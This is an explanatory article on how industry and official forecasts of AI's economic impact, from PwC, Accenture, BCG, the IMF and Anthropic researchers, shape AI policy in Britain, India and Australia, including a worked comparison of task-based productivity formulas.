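# How industry forecasts of AI's economic impact shape AI policy

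## What an AI impact forecast is and how it reaches policy

An AI impact forecast is a published estimate of how artificial intelligence, or a rule about it, will affect output, jobs, costs or public revenue by some future date. Banks and consultancies published many of these forecasts in 2023, soon after chatbots reached the general public, and AI companies, trade associations, think tanks and official bodies have added many since. Governments cite them when writing AI strategies and deciding what to spend, as do companies and their associations when arguing for or against a law.

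Forecasts of AI's economic impact vary widely, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they measure different things. In a comparison by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's (MIT's) Sloan School of Management, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected AI to affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide, the investment bank Goldman Sachs expected it to add $7 trillion, or 7%, to world output over ten years, and the consultancy McKinsey put the gain at $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expected a gain closer to 1% of US output over a decade. The IMF figure counts jobs exposed to AI. Exposure is the share of work tasks that AI could technically perform or speed up, and high exposure need not lead to any job losses.

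### Who makes the forecasts

Consultancies sell advice, and their forecasts partly serve to advertise it. Saleem, Dhuey and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing referencing patterns in grey literature*, note that consulting firms may publish research as part of paid work or to attract clients. The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington go further in their book *The Big Con*, summarised by Fortune (2026), arguing that consultants create an "impression of value" and little else. A forecast of gradual change can also help sell consulting. In *Four AI misconceptions that deserve greater scrutiny*, published by the consultancy EY, Daco and Butman (2026) wrote that AI's impact would be "real but gradual", on a web page that also links to EY's strategy services.

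AI companies publish their own forecasts and pay for others. Google commissioned the 2023 study behind the growth figure in Britain's AI strategy, as a minister confirmed in a written answer to Parliament (Spencer and Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, employs an economics team and says in *What will our economic future look like?* that it aims to make the transition beneficial for society, including workers. Anthropic also sells the product whose effects the team estimates, and a large estimate, even an alarming one, makes that product look important to investors and lawmakers.

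Trade associations speak for their member firms and usually estimate what a bill would cost those firms or the wider economy. Think tanks sell nothing directly but depend on donors, some of whom are AI companies. Official bodies, such as the IMF, central banks and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, have no AI to sell, but a government that has built its growth plans around AI has its own reason to favor a high figure. Commissioned research, a study paid for by a party with a stake in its conclusion, deserves closer checking for that reason, though knowing who paid doesn't show whether the payment affected the result.

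### The task-based formula

Several of the best-known estimates come from one short formula for predicting the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, built the formula on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when part of an economy's work becomes cheaper, the whole economy gains in proportion to that part's share of total output.

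TFP gain = share of work exposed to AI × share of that work profitable to automate × labour cost saved × labour's share of value added

Acemoglu estimates that AI will change 4.6% of the economy's work within ten years (0.20 × 0.23). Labour costs on that work fall by 27%, and labour accounts for only 53.5% of the value added, so the economy as a whole gains 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn.

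*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses the same formula with 0.60 for exposure, 0.50 for profitability, 0.40 for the cost saving and 0.57 for the labour share. The result is 6.8%, about ten times Acemoglu's 0.66%. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lets users compare the two sets of inputs and try their own. Exposure differs most, by a factor of three. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, exposure accounts for 47% of the gap between the two results, profitability for 33%, the cost saving for 17% and the labour share for 3%. Tripling Acemoglu's exposure figure alone would raise his result to 2%.

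The 20% exposure figure goes back to Eloundou and colleagues, who asked task by task whether a language model could greatly shorten the time needed. The 60% figure comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the human abilities that work requires. Aghion and Bunel also had to assume that exposed tasks make up roughly the same share of GDP as they do of all tasks.

The profitability input is weaker in both forecasts. Acemoglu's 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated it for computer vision (software that interprets images) at the costs of the time. Aghion and Bunel objected that using this figure holds AI's price constant for ten years and generalises from one branch of the technology. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, the profitable share rises to about 50% within the decade; if they fall by 50% a year, it rises to about 80%.

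To estimate the cost saving, Acemoglu averaged the results of two experiments, in which productivity rose 40% for analysts and 14% for customer-service staff. Aghion and Bunel added a third, in which programmers gained 55.8%. Acemoglu had left that study out because its task was too narrowly defined. Aghion and Bunel also replaced the 14% with the gain of about 25% that customer-service staff reached after some months. Together, the two changes raise the average to 40%. Such choices are defensible, but their effects compound. Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points a year with every input at the low end of the published evidence and 1.24 with every input at the high end, a range of nearly 18 to 1.

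*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses a close variant of the formula for three scenarios running to 2030. The second input is the share of the affected work that people actually do with AI, whether or not doing more of it with AI would be profitable. The paper measures the saving in logarithms, so a saving of 0.80 means that productivity on a task more than doubles.

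| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work exposed or affected | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share profitable, or in use | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 40% | 0.30 (log) | 0.45 (log) | 0.80 (log) |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
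| Points per year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

The modest scenario gives the same figure as Acemoglu's estimate, but over a different time horizon. The gain grows almost twentyfold between the modest and the extreme scenario, and here no single input dominates: the affected share rises by a factor of 2.5, the saving by 2.7 and actual use by 3. Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that an AI that "can do amazing things" has no economic effect if nobody uses it.

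Official forecasters use similar tools, and their estimates are often closer to industry's than to Acemoglu's. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) attribute the range of predictions, from 0.1 to about 1 percentage point or more of labour productivity growth a year, to the choice of model and assumptions. A policy brief on OECD research, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, gives 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for countries such as the US and the UK, depending on how fast firms adopt AI, and 0.2 to 0.8 for countries such as Italy and Japan. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, modelled 65 US industries separately and estimated up to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year. Such agreement lends some support to an industry figure, but the support is weaker when both sides have drawn on the same few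 experiments and exposure scores.

The formula also omits some factors. Aghion and Bunel point to AI's help in producing new ideas, which would raise their figure, and to weak competition among AI suppliers, which would lower it. Korinek and colleagues did model new ideas and found the effect small by 2030, though they regard their result as a lower bound. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle objects that nearly all such studies deal with supply, and few cover what people would want the extra productivity for. Faster progress in AI won't necessarily make forecasters agree. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

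### Baseline, attribution and net effects

Forecasters measure gains against a baseline, which is the future they assume would happen without the technology or rule they are studying. Korinek and colleagues assume that the US economy would grow by 2% a year without AI. In their extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 49% higher than in 2024, 40% higher than in mid-2026, and 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Only the last figure isolates AI's contribution. It is more than double the 13.4% gain in total factor productivity because businesses also build up far more capital in this scenario. Baselines also matter when comparing forecasts. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* had to assume 2% baseline growth to put rival estimates on one chart.

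Baselines matter as much when forecasting the effects of a law. Suppose a bill requires companies to test their models for safety. A company that already does so will spend little extra, so an estimate that assumes no testing without the bill will count money the company would have spent anyway as a cost of the bill.

Attribution is the share of a gain or loss that the forecaster credits to one cause. Besides the formula, Aghion and Bunel tried a historical method. Labour productivity in Europe grew by 1.8% a year before the First World War and by 3.1% between 1921 and 1932, as factories electrified. In the US, growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% a year as computers and the internet spread. They reason that AI will add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it is like electricity, and 0.8 if it is like computing. They excluded the war years and immediate reconstruction, but the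 calculation still credits all of each acceleration to the new technology, so anything else that raised productivity in those years is also counted in the forecast for AI.

Gross and net effects differ most for jobs. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, employment in management, professional, sales and office work falls by 3.9% between mid-2026 and 2030, a loss equal to a little over 2% of the whole labour force. Other occupations absorb most of that loss, and unemployment rises by 0.8 percentage points, to 4.6%. A witness can quote the gross loss or the net change to a committee, depending on whether they want to alarm or calm it. The distinction also applies to regulation. Compliance cost, what a firm spends to meet a rule, is a gross figure because it doesn't subtract the harm the rule prevents. Some studies feed compliance costs into a regional economic model such as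 REMI, software that turns an assumed change in costs into changes in jobs and output. The resulting job losses depend on the assumed costs, however detailed the model is.

### When a scenario becomes a prediction

Korinek and colleagues wrote that their scenarios "are not predictions" and declined to attach probabilities to them. Each scenario estimates how much higher output would be if AI affected a given amount of work and people used it to a given extent. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) kept these conditions by giving the share of tasks done with AI beside each growth figure, and quoted one of the economists as saying that nothing was predetermined. The Indian outlet Mathrubhumi also described three possible paths, but called the work Anthropic's "latest economic outlook" and wrote that the extreme scenario "projects 15% annual GDP growth",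 a line that reads as a prediction when repeated on its own.

Extreme scenarios are especially easy to quote without their caveats. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published their own scenarios and, according to Moneywise, cautioned that little empirical evidence supported putting much weight on either extreme. People can also keep quoting a figure after it has been corrected. The April 2024 draft of Acemoglu's paper put the ten-year gain at no more than 0.71%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The formula gives that figure with a labour share of 0.57. The later input of 0.535 lowers it to 0.66%, yet AI Frontiers still quoted 0.71% afterwards. This difference is trivial, but a large error can persist in the same way.

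Governments can keep the conditions attached to a forecast. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane) reports that the UK Government Office for Science developed five AI scenarios so that officials could test policies against several futures, which does not require a single number.

### Routes into policy

Forecasts reach policy most visibly through national AI strategies. Officials drafting a strategy want a figure for what is at stake, and a well-known firm can usually supply one. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes earlier research by Bareis and Katzenbach on policy documents from China, the US, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. Officials who already take AI's arrival as settled can easily fit a forecast of large gains into their strategy.

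Consultations let outsiders submit estimates directly to the people writing a rule. Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite Bakiner, who analysed 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act and found that different groups framed the problem in conflicting ways and often disagreed with lawmakers about how the nature of AI should inform regulation. Later in the process, officials set out a proposal's expected costs and benefits in an impact assessment. Firms hold much of the information about what compliance would cost them, which gives industry an advantage at this stage that doesn't depend on persuasion. Testimony is less rigorous, because a witness at a hearing can cite a number that nobody present has checked, and the next speaker can then cite the transcript as a source.

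Press coverage affects all of these at once, since ministers, legislators and their staff read it. Staff who move between companies or consultancies and ministries also bring familiar figures and ways of estimating with them, and this influence is harder to trace than a citation. Academic experts can play a similar part. Philippe Aghion co-chaired the French government's AI commission, whose 2024 report gave an estimate of the same order as the one he and Bunel published.

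### What consultancy reports cite

A figure that reaches a minister often owes its credibility to the name of the firm that published it. Two studies of references suggest that the name is a poor guarantee of quality. *Easy to read, easier to write* (Mackenzie, Radeljić and Heslinga, 2025) is a bibliometric review (an analysis of what publications cite) of recent consultancy reports about AI in business, policymaking and strategic management. It found that the reports were widely used, and attributed this to their focus on clients' problems, fast production and easy access. It judged the quality of the evidence "often unsatisfactory" because consultancies cited one another's reports, relied on surveys whose methods they did not disclose, and gave poor references or none. When several firms repeat a figure, a reader may mistake one estimate for several independent ones.

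Saleem and colleagues studied reports on a related subject, the skills that workers will need in future. They collected 234 reports from two decades, 79 by consultancies and 155 by international organisations such as the OECD and the World Bank. The median consultancy report listed 13 references, and the median report from an international organisation listed 41. In the median consultancy report, 38% of the references were to the firm's own publications, compared with 18% for international organisations. Academics who study citation consider anything above 20% excessive. Among sources that appeared at least twice in the sample, the median consultancy report cited no scholarly work. The sample probably makes the firms look better than they are, because Saleem and colleagues excluded reports with no references. Having few references makes a forecast hard to check, though not necessarily wrong.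 The sample ends in early 2020, before the boom in generative AI.

AI has since made the checking harder. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined a 2025 report on AI by the consultancy KPMG and classed 40 of its 45 citation titles as fake. GPTZero said most of them looked like garbled paraphrases of real sources. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reported that only five citations accurately pointed to real sources. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *GPTZero Flags Fabricated Citations in PwC Middle East Reports* describes similar findings about four reports from another consultancy, PwC, which said it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations". These reports were not growth forecasts, and GPTZero has an interest in finding such cases. But the evidence does not come only from GPTZero. EY withdrew a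 study of its own after discovering invented footnotes, and Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government.

### Four questions about influence

A forecast may change a law even if its foundations are weak, so its influence has to be judged separately from its quality. This means checking whether the figure was cited, whether anyone with power over the decision gave it as a reason, whether the text or timing of a policy changed, and whether that change would have happened without the forecast.

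Documents and transcripts usually answer the first question. The second requires more attention to who is speaking and where the number appears. A growth figure in a minister's foreword may be there to lend weight to a settled plan, while a cost estimate that a legislator cites when moving an amendment is at least part of the stated case for it. Stated reasons can still mislead, since politicians also look for figures after they have made up their minds. Answering the third question requires comparing drafts, votes and deadlines from before and after the forecast appeared.

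The fourth is the hardest, because nobody can rerun the decision without the forecast, but there can be indirect evidence. If officials had announced the change before the figure came out, the figure did not cause it. If comparable governments did the same thing without any such estimate, other pressures were probably sufficient. If a government abandons a figure but keeps the policy, the policy did not depend on the figure by then. Beliefs are also hard to separate from preferences. Karger and colleagues found that experts strongly favour targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supports a job guarantee and a universal basic income, and that these preferences go along with different forecasts. The forecasts may have shaped the preferences, or the other way round.

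Performativity is the capacity of a model or forecast to change what it describes once people act on it. A forecast can be self-fulfilling, as when investors who expect an AI boom pay for the construction that produces one, or self-defeating, as when a government responds to a warning of job losses by preventing them.

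## Growth forecasts in the British and Indian AI strategies

In 2016 and 2017 the consultancies Accenture and PwC published some of the first widely quoted estimates of what AI would add to national economies. Britain and India used these estimates in their first AI strategies soon afterwards. Both governments have since cited newer figures, some from official bodies, but their policy of promoting AI has changed little.

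### How PwC reached $15.7 trillion

PwC launched its report *Sizing the Prize* in June 2017 at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China. Its headline estimate was that AI could make world GDP up to 14% higher in 2030, a gain of $15.7 trillion. PwC explained the method in February 2018 in *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence*. The $15.7 trillion is in addition to PwC's baseline, in which world output would grow from about $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion by 2030 without the new AI.

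PwC first estimated how AI affected labour productivity in different regions, and combined the result with its earlier study of which jobs machines could take over. Its specialists also worked with Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, on how AI might improve products. They scored uses of AI from 1 to 5 for qualities such as personalisation and time saved, according to PwC's summary of the method. PwC then put both sets of results into a computable general equilibrium model, a simulation in which households, firms and governments respond to changing prices until supply matches demand. The model used trade data for 140 countries and 57 sectors, so a gain in one industry also changed the sales of its suppliers abroad.

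Higher consumer demand accounts for 58% of the gain in 2030, or $9.1 trillion. In PwC's model, better products raise demand, new firms enter the market to meet it, and competition lowers prices, which leads people to buy more. Few earlier studies had tried to measure this effect, and PwC acknowledged that quantifying product quality was the hardest step because there was so little research to draw on. Productivity gains alone would add about $6.6 trillion, less than 6% of baseline GDP.

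When PwC tested some of its assumptions, the estimated gain fell to $11.2 trillion if the world took ten years longer to adopt AI, and to $15.2 trillion if better quality mattered 35% less to consumers. PwC published no test of what would happen if its estimate of AI's effect on productivity were too high. A 2016 study by the consultancy Analysis Group estimated a gain of only $1.49 to $2.95 trillion over ten years, even though Facebook funded the study.

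PwC also warned against reading the result as a growth forecast, and described it as the potential "size of the economic prize". One reason it gave was that the model holds everything else constant, so a financial crisis or a trade war could cancel the gain. The other was that the baseline assumes past trends in technological progress will continue. If AI only replaces the contribution of older technologies as they fade, the baseline already includes some of the $15.7 trillion, and PwC said it could not easily separate that part from the rest. For the same reasons, world GDP in 2030 will not be enough to show whether the estimate was right.

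These cautions soon disappeared. Writing for the World Economic Forum at the time of the launch, Chainey (2017) said that world GDP "will be 14% higher", leaving out "up to". PwC also left it out of a table in its own technical report that compared its study with its rivals' studies. In a later paper on national strategies, *Gaining National Competitive Advantage through Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, PwC cited the $15.7 trillion to explain why governments were "eager to claim their share", and urged business leaders to help shape those strategies.

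In 2025, PwC estimated that AI could raise world GDP by up to 15% by 2035, but by only 8% if trust and cooperation were lower and by 1% in a pessimistic case, the Cyprus Mail reported. The highest figure is close to the one in PwC's 2017 study, but for a date five years later. The lowest is far below anything in that study, which forecast a 9.8% gain even with the slowest adoption. PwC made the larger gain depend on responsible deployment, strong governance and public trust, so a minister could cite the forecast to support regulating AI as easily as to support building it faster. PwC had a commercial interest in either case, and promoted its new platform for running AI agents alongside the report.

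### Two consultancies' figures in Britain's 2018 sector deal

Accenture's *Why AI is the future of growth* forecast larger gains than PwC's study. According to PwC's summary, Accenture treated AI as a new factor of production, alongside labour and capital, and expected it to double growth rates by 2035. American growth would rise from 2.6% to 4.6% a year, making the economy 35% larger than it would otherwise be. Only 3.8 percentage points of that 35% came from total factor productivity; most of the rest came from automation and from making existing workers and equipment more productive. Accenture assumed that AI would achieve half of its technical potential to replace labour. It also assumed that employment would stay constant in the long run, so the forecast is not evidence that AI will cause no lasting job losses.

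The British government asked the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti to review the country's AI industry. In their October 2017 report, they cited Accenture's estimate that AI could add £630 billion to the British economy by 2035, raising annual growth from 2.5% to 3.9%. They also drew on PwC's estimate of a smaller gain by an earlier date.

Ministers chose the smaller figure when they launched the AI sector deal, an agreement between government and industry, in April 2018. The UK government (2018) described a "£232 billion opportunity" by 2030, equal to 10% of GDP, a figure that DataIQ, a trade publication, traced to PwC. In *Margot James' statement on AI Sector Deal*, the digital minister also used PwC's vocabulary. She called the "economic prize" clear and said AI could add 10% to GDP "if adoption is widespread" and raise productivity by up to 30%.

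Hall and Pesenti had taken the 30% from a different source, Bank of America Merrill Lynch, along with an estimate of savings of up to 25%. The 30% applied only to some industries, but James left out that limit, and the magazine Raconteur credited both numbers to PwC. A year later, in *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019), the government restored the words "in some industries" but listed the £232 billion as Britain's potential without mentioning widespread adoption. Each change was small and none looks like an attempt to mislead, but together they made two firms' estimates look like settled facts about the economy.

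The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* offered up to £603 million of newly allocated funding, including contributions from industry and universities, and up to £342 million from existing budgets. Its executive summary contains no GDP forecast. Ministers instead justified the package there by citing the recommendations of Hall and Pesenti, who had wanted more skilled workers, better access to data and stronger institutions. A government could accept that case even if it expected AI to add only half of the £232 billion that PwC had estimated. PwC's estimate was already in circulation when ministers chose AI as one of four "Grand Challenges" in their industrial strategy, and it may have helped AI's case then, but it did not visibly determine how much they spent.

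### Where the £47 billion came from

The Labour government elected in 2024 asked the technology investor Matt Clifford for a new plan. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) appeared on 13 January 2025 with 50 recommendations, which the government agreed to take forward. Press coverage often linked the plan to a gain of £47 billion a year, but that figure comes from the accompanying press release, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), not the plan itself. In the release, the government cited an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year "if AI is fully embraced". It said those gains, if fully realised, "could be worth up to an average £47 billion" a year over a decade. Computer Weekly included all these conditions in its report.

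The IMF's April 2024 estimate was a range of 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points a year, as Williams (2024) reported in *IMF predicts AI could boost UK economic growth by 16%*, but the government used only the top figure. The 16% in that headline helps to explain the £47 billion. An extra 1.5% a year compounds to about 16% over ten years, and 16% of a British economy worth roughly £2.9 trillion is about £460 billion, or £46 billion for each year. The £47 billion therefore seems to be the average amount by which the gain would grow each year, which would make the economy some £470 billion larger by the tenth year.

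This estimate came from an official body, but the IMF did not include it in its main forecast for Britain. In its 2024 report on the country, the IMF put long-term potential growth at 1.3% a year and treated AI as a possible source of additional growth, with "high uncertainty surrounding its impact on productivity". The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, had already presented the 1.5-point figure to the incoming government. Its paper *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* described AI as a second engine of growth but called the timing of the gains highly uncertain.

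More recent IMF work by Bellon, Deb and colleagues, *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (2026), cites smaller gains of 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of total factor productivity growth a year. This measure excludes growth from additional equipment, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier one, but the top of the range is only a third of the 1.5 points in the press release. Accenture raised its estimate of the share of British working hours that AI could "enable" from 47% to 82%, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Harnessing frontier AI capabilities to unlock frontline productivity and growth* (2026). This estimate measures exposure, which can rise quickly as models improve even if firms are slow to reorganise their work.

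### The argument in the action plan itself

Clifford's plan contains one forecast for the whole economy, that AI adoption will add £400 billion by 2030. The plan uses this forecast to introduce three recommendations on getting businesses to use AI, and a footnote cites a study that the consultancy Public First wrote for Google. Public First later produced another estimate in a report that Microsoft commissioned and promoted as *AI could boost UK GDP by £550 billion by 2035, research shows*.

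The plan's main argument doesn't depend on either figure, and replacing £400 billion with £100 billion would not undermine it. Clifford wrote that nobody could be certain what AI would look like in ten years, but that the risks of investing too little seemed much greater than the risks of investing too much. Even if progress slowed, Britain would benefit from using existing systems and from better infrastructure and skills. If progress continued, having a stake in advanced AI could matter a great deal. He called this an "asymmetric bet". A critic could fairly ask how much a losing bet would cost, since the plan gives no overall total.

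The plan's most specific target is based on technical projections, which officials can compare with actual use and prices every year. Clifford recommended expanding the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded computers for researchers, at least twentyfold by 2030. In his notes, he assumes that the computing power AI requires will keep growing fourfold each year, and that by 2030 each pound spent on AI chips will buy eight times as much computing. He called the existing estimates on skills "imprecise and outdated" and told the government to measure the shortage before trying to fill it, but he did not apply the same test to the £400 billion figure.

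### Savings from AI in the public sector

In a July 2024 study, the Tony Blair Institute also estimated that AI could help with more than 40% of the tasks that public-sector workers perform. Its researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 descriptions of nearly 20,000 work tasks from an American database of occupations and had the model rate which ones AI could help with.

Critics quoted by the technology site 404 Media objected that asking a language model what AI can do produces plausible text but no evidence about real workplaces. This is a strong objection, because the model's ratings are not based on observing, for example, a benefits officer at work, and a short description leaves out much of what makes a task difficult, such as missing records or legal responsibility for a mistake. The institute defended the method on the grounds that people could not easily rate so many tasks by hand. The method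 also had a respectable precedent in the study behind Acemoglu's exposure figure, for which Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate tasks, but they had people rate the tasks too and compared the results. Even accurate ratings would show only exposure, and the institute needed further assumptions about time saved and staffing to convert them into a monetary estimate.

The institute's funding made the study more contentious. Its largest donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which sells cloud computing and AI services to governments. Executives from Oracle and the institute both welcomed the action plan in the government's press release. This does not prove that the money influenced the ratings, which outsiders could in principle repeat. The clearest trace of the institute's work in Clifford's plan is a fairly modest one, a citation of another of its papers in a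 recommendation to pay government technologists at least 75% of private-sector rates.

Ministers often mention a saving of £45 billion a year alongside these estimates. It comes from the *State of digital government review*, which the technology department published on 21 January 2025, eight days after the action plan. The figure covers savings and productivity benefits from fully digitising public services, including changes that need no AI, such as moving paper forms online. Much of it is staff time. If a department saves its caseworkers an hour a day, it saves money only by employing fewer of them, though it may use the time to handle more cases instead. The government had agreed to Clifford's recommendations on using AI in public services before the review came out.

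### BCG's £400 billion to £1 trillion

In 2026 the consultancy BCG estimated Britain's gain from AI at £400 billion to £1 trillion over ten years, or 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year. BCG published its method in an *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note*, so the estimate is easier to examine than most. It applied the task-based formula to each of 19 sectors, but replaced the share of work that is profitable to automate with the increase in adoption by firms.

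The result depends heavily on adoption, which BCG assumed would rise from 8% of firms in 2026 to 76% in 2036, following the path of the internet. The 8% includes only firms that process data with machine learning. In the same official survey, about 35% of firms reported using some kind of AI. BCG argued that the narrower measure better reflects the deep use that raises productivity. Starting from 35% instead, with the same 76% endpoint, would cut the gain by about two-fifths.

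Several other choices push the estimate up. Where a source gave a range of productivity gains, BCG used the upper limit. It also counted time saved as an equal gain in productivity, which assumes that workers use all of that time productively. Some of its evidence came from its own client work. BCG also made choices that lower the estimate. It assumed that AI would get no better than it was in 2026, which already looks too cautious, and used a default gain of 15% per worker where others had used 30%. The low scenario has every sector using off-the-shelf tools, and the higher ones add systems tailored to particular industries. Consultancies are paid to help install such systems, so the gap between the scenarios is also an argument for hiring them.

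BCG's total is the sum of the gains over ten years, whereas PwC's $15.7 trillion is the gain in a single year. If Britain's annual gain grew by £47 billion each year, the ten-year total would be about £2.6 trillion, more than twice BCG's highest scenario. BCG, like PwC before it, said its estimate was "not a GDP forecast".

### Budgets and the missing AI bill

Some decisions were still open when ministers announced the £47 billion. In its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the government accepted the twentyfold expansion of public computing and promised a first "AI Growth Zone", an area with faster planning decisions and better access to power for data centres. It only partly agreed to a few recommendations, including one on visas for graduates of leading AI universities. Funding for regulators and for the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, would depend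 on the Spending Review later that spring. Spending on AI therefore had to compete with spending on hospitals and defence, and a forecast of national output is little help in deciding how to divide a fixed budget between them.

At first, the government still planned to regulate AI despite the forecast of large gains. Ministers had promised in the 2024 King's Speech to regulate the most powerful models, a commitment they recalled in the *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023*. In its response to Clifford, the government repeated its promise to consult on legislation. Clifford wanted to preserve Britain's "pro-innovation" approach, but he also wrote that the government should quickly clarify how it would regulate frontier models.

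The British government introduced no AI bill in 2025. In February, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it to align with the new Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Hopes of growth may have made both reasons more persuasive, since a government counting on American investment has more to lose from a dispute with Washington. But the £47 billion forecast was already public when ministers were still promising to consult, so it cannot by itself explain why they changed course.

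Forecasts are more useful for such choices when they compare policies. Bellon and colleagues modelled how British firms adopt AI and found that halving regulatory constraints and training more people in AI skills could together raise the output gains by two-thirds. They advised the government to prioritise both and clarify its regulatory framework. Their figures also depend on a model, but a minister can at least use them to decide between training and deregulation. In its *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026), the government aimed to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 and said people would adopt it widely only if they were confident it was safe.

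### India's two estimates

In June 2018, India's government think tank, NITI Aayog, published its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, which used Accenture's estimate that AI could raise India's annual growth rate by 1.3 percentage points by 2035. In his budget speech that February, the finance minister had told NITI Aayog to set up a national AI programme, so the estimate supported a decision the government had already made.

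The strategy concentrated on healthcare, agriculture, education, cities and transport. NITI Aayog chose these fields for their social benefits, and argued that private companies would not serve some of them well without public help. Accenture's growth figure could not have been the basis for that choice, because it covered the whole economy and did not compare sectors. The figure may have helped NITI Aayog persuade other ministries that AI deserved attention, but major funding was slow to follow. The cabinet did not approve the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.25 billion), until March 2024.

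In September 2025 NITI Aayog issued a new estimate that AI could add $500 to $600 billion to India's economy by 2035, beyond the growth expected without it. The economy was then worth roughly $4 trillion a year. In *The AI gold rush*, a column in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Datta expected the largest effects in information technology and finance, citing NITI Aayog's work, but called all such projections "guesstimates". He contrasted them with money that companies had committed, including $15 billion from Google for a data centre in Visakhapatnam.

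NITI Aayog presented the gain as part of what India would need to grow 8% a year, a target the government had already adopted. An estimate that starts from a target can show how much AI would have to contribute, but it is weaker evidence that AI will contribute that much. The cabinet had approved the IndiaAI Mission's budget eighteen months earlier. In November 2025 India issued AI guidelines that relied mainly on existing laws, but ministers had already told parliament in April 2023 that they were not considering a law to regulate AI.

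## Australia's growth estimate and the pause on AI guardrails

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses of AI, which would have required companies to test their models, plan for risks and disclose more about their data. The Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic reform, later estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy and told ministers to pause the guardrails. The government followed this advice in December 2025, when it dropped the guardrails in its first National AI Plan. The British and Indian forecasts had supported AI in general, while the Australian estimate came with advice about a particular rule.

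### From guardrails to the National AI Plan

The industry department first published the guardrails as voluntary standards in August 2024, when Ed Husic was minister. The government proposed making them compulsory a month later, according to the Productivity Commission's final inquiry report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). The government also suggested treating every general-purpose model above a technical threshold as high-risk, but had not yet chosen the threshold.

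In July 2025 OpenAI published *AI in Australia*, an "economic blueprint" written with the consultancy Mandala. It estimated that Australia would gain A$115 billion a year from AI by 2030. OpenAI's chief economist met policymakers in Canberra just before the release, according to Mumbrella's *OpenAI calls on Canberra for tax breaks in AI economic blueprint*.

The Commission released its interim report, which included the A$116 billion estimate, on 5 August. It advised the government to pause the guardrails and to use AI-specific regulation only as "a last resort", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, welcomed the report and promised a "middle course". On 2 December the National AI Plan set the guardrails aside in favour of existing laws. *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation*, a news report, described the plan's focus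 as AI's "economic benefits". The Commission submitted its final report on 10 December and welcomed the change.

### Two figures of almost the same size

OpenAI took its A$115 billion estimate from a 2023 report by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry association, and credited the report in a footnote. The report covered only generative AI, and the A$115 billion came from the fastest of its three adoption scenarios. The medium and slow scenarios gave A$75 billion and A$45 billion, InnovationAus reported. OpenAI left out these lower figures and wrote that AI "is forecast to contribute" A$115 billion. Some news coverage, including Saarinen's (2025) *OpenAI predicts AI could provide $115b boost for Australia*, credited OpenAI with the estimate, while Capital Brief's *OpenAI season* noted that the company was citing other research.

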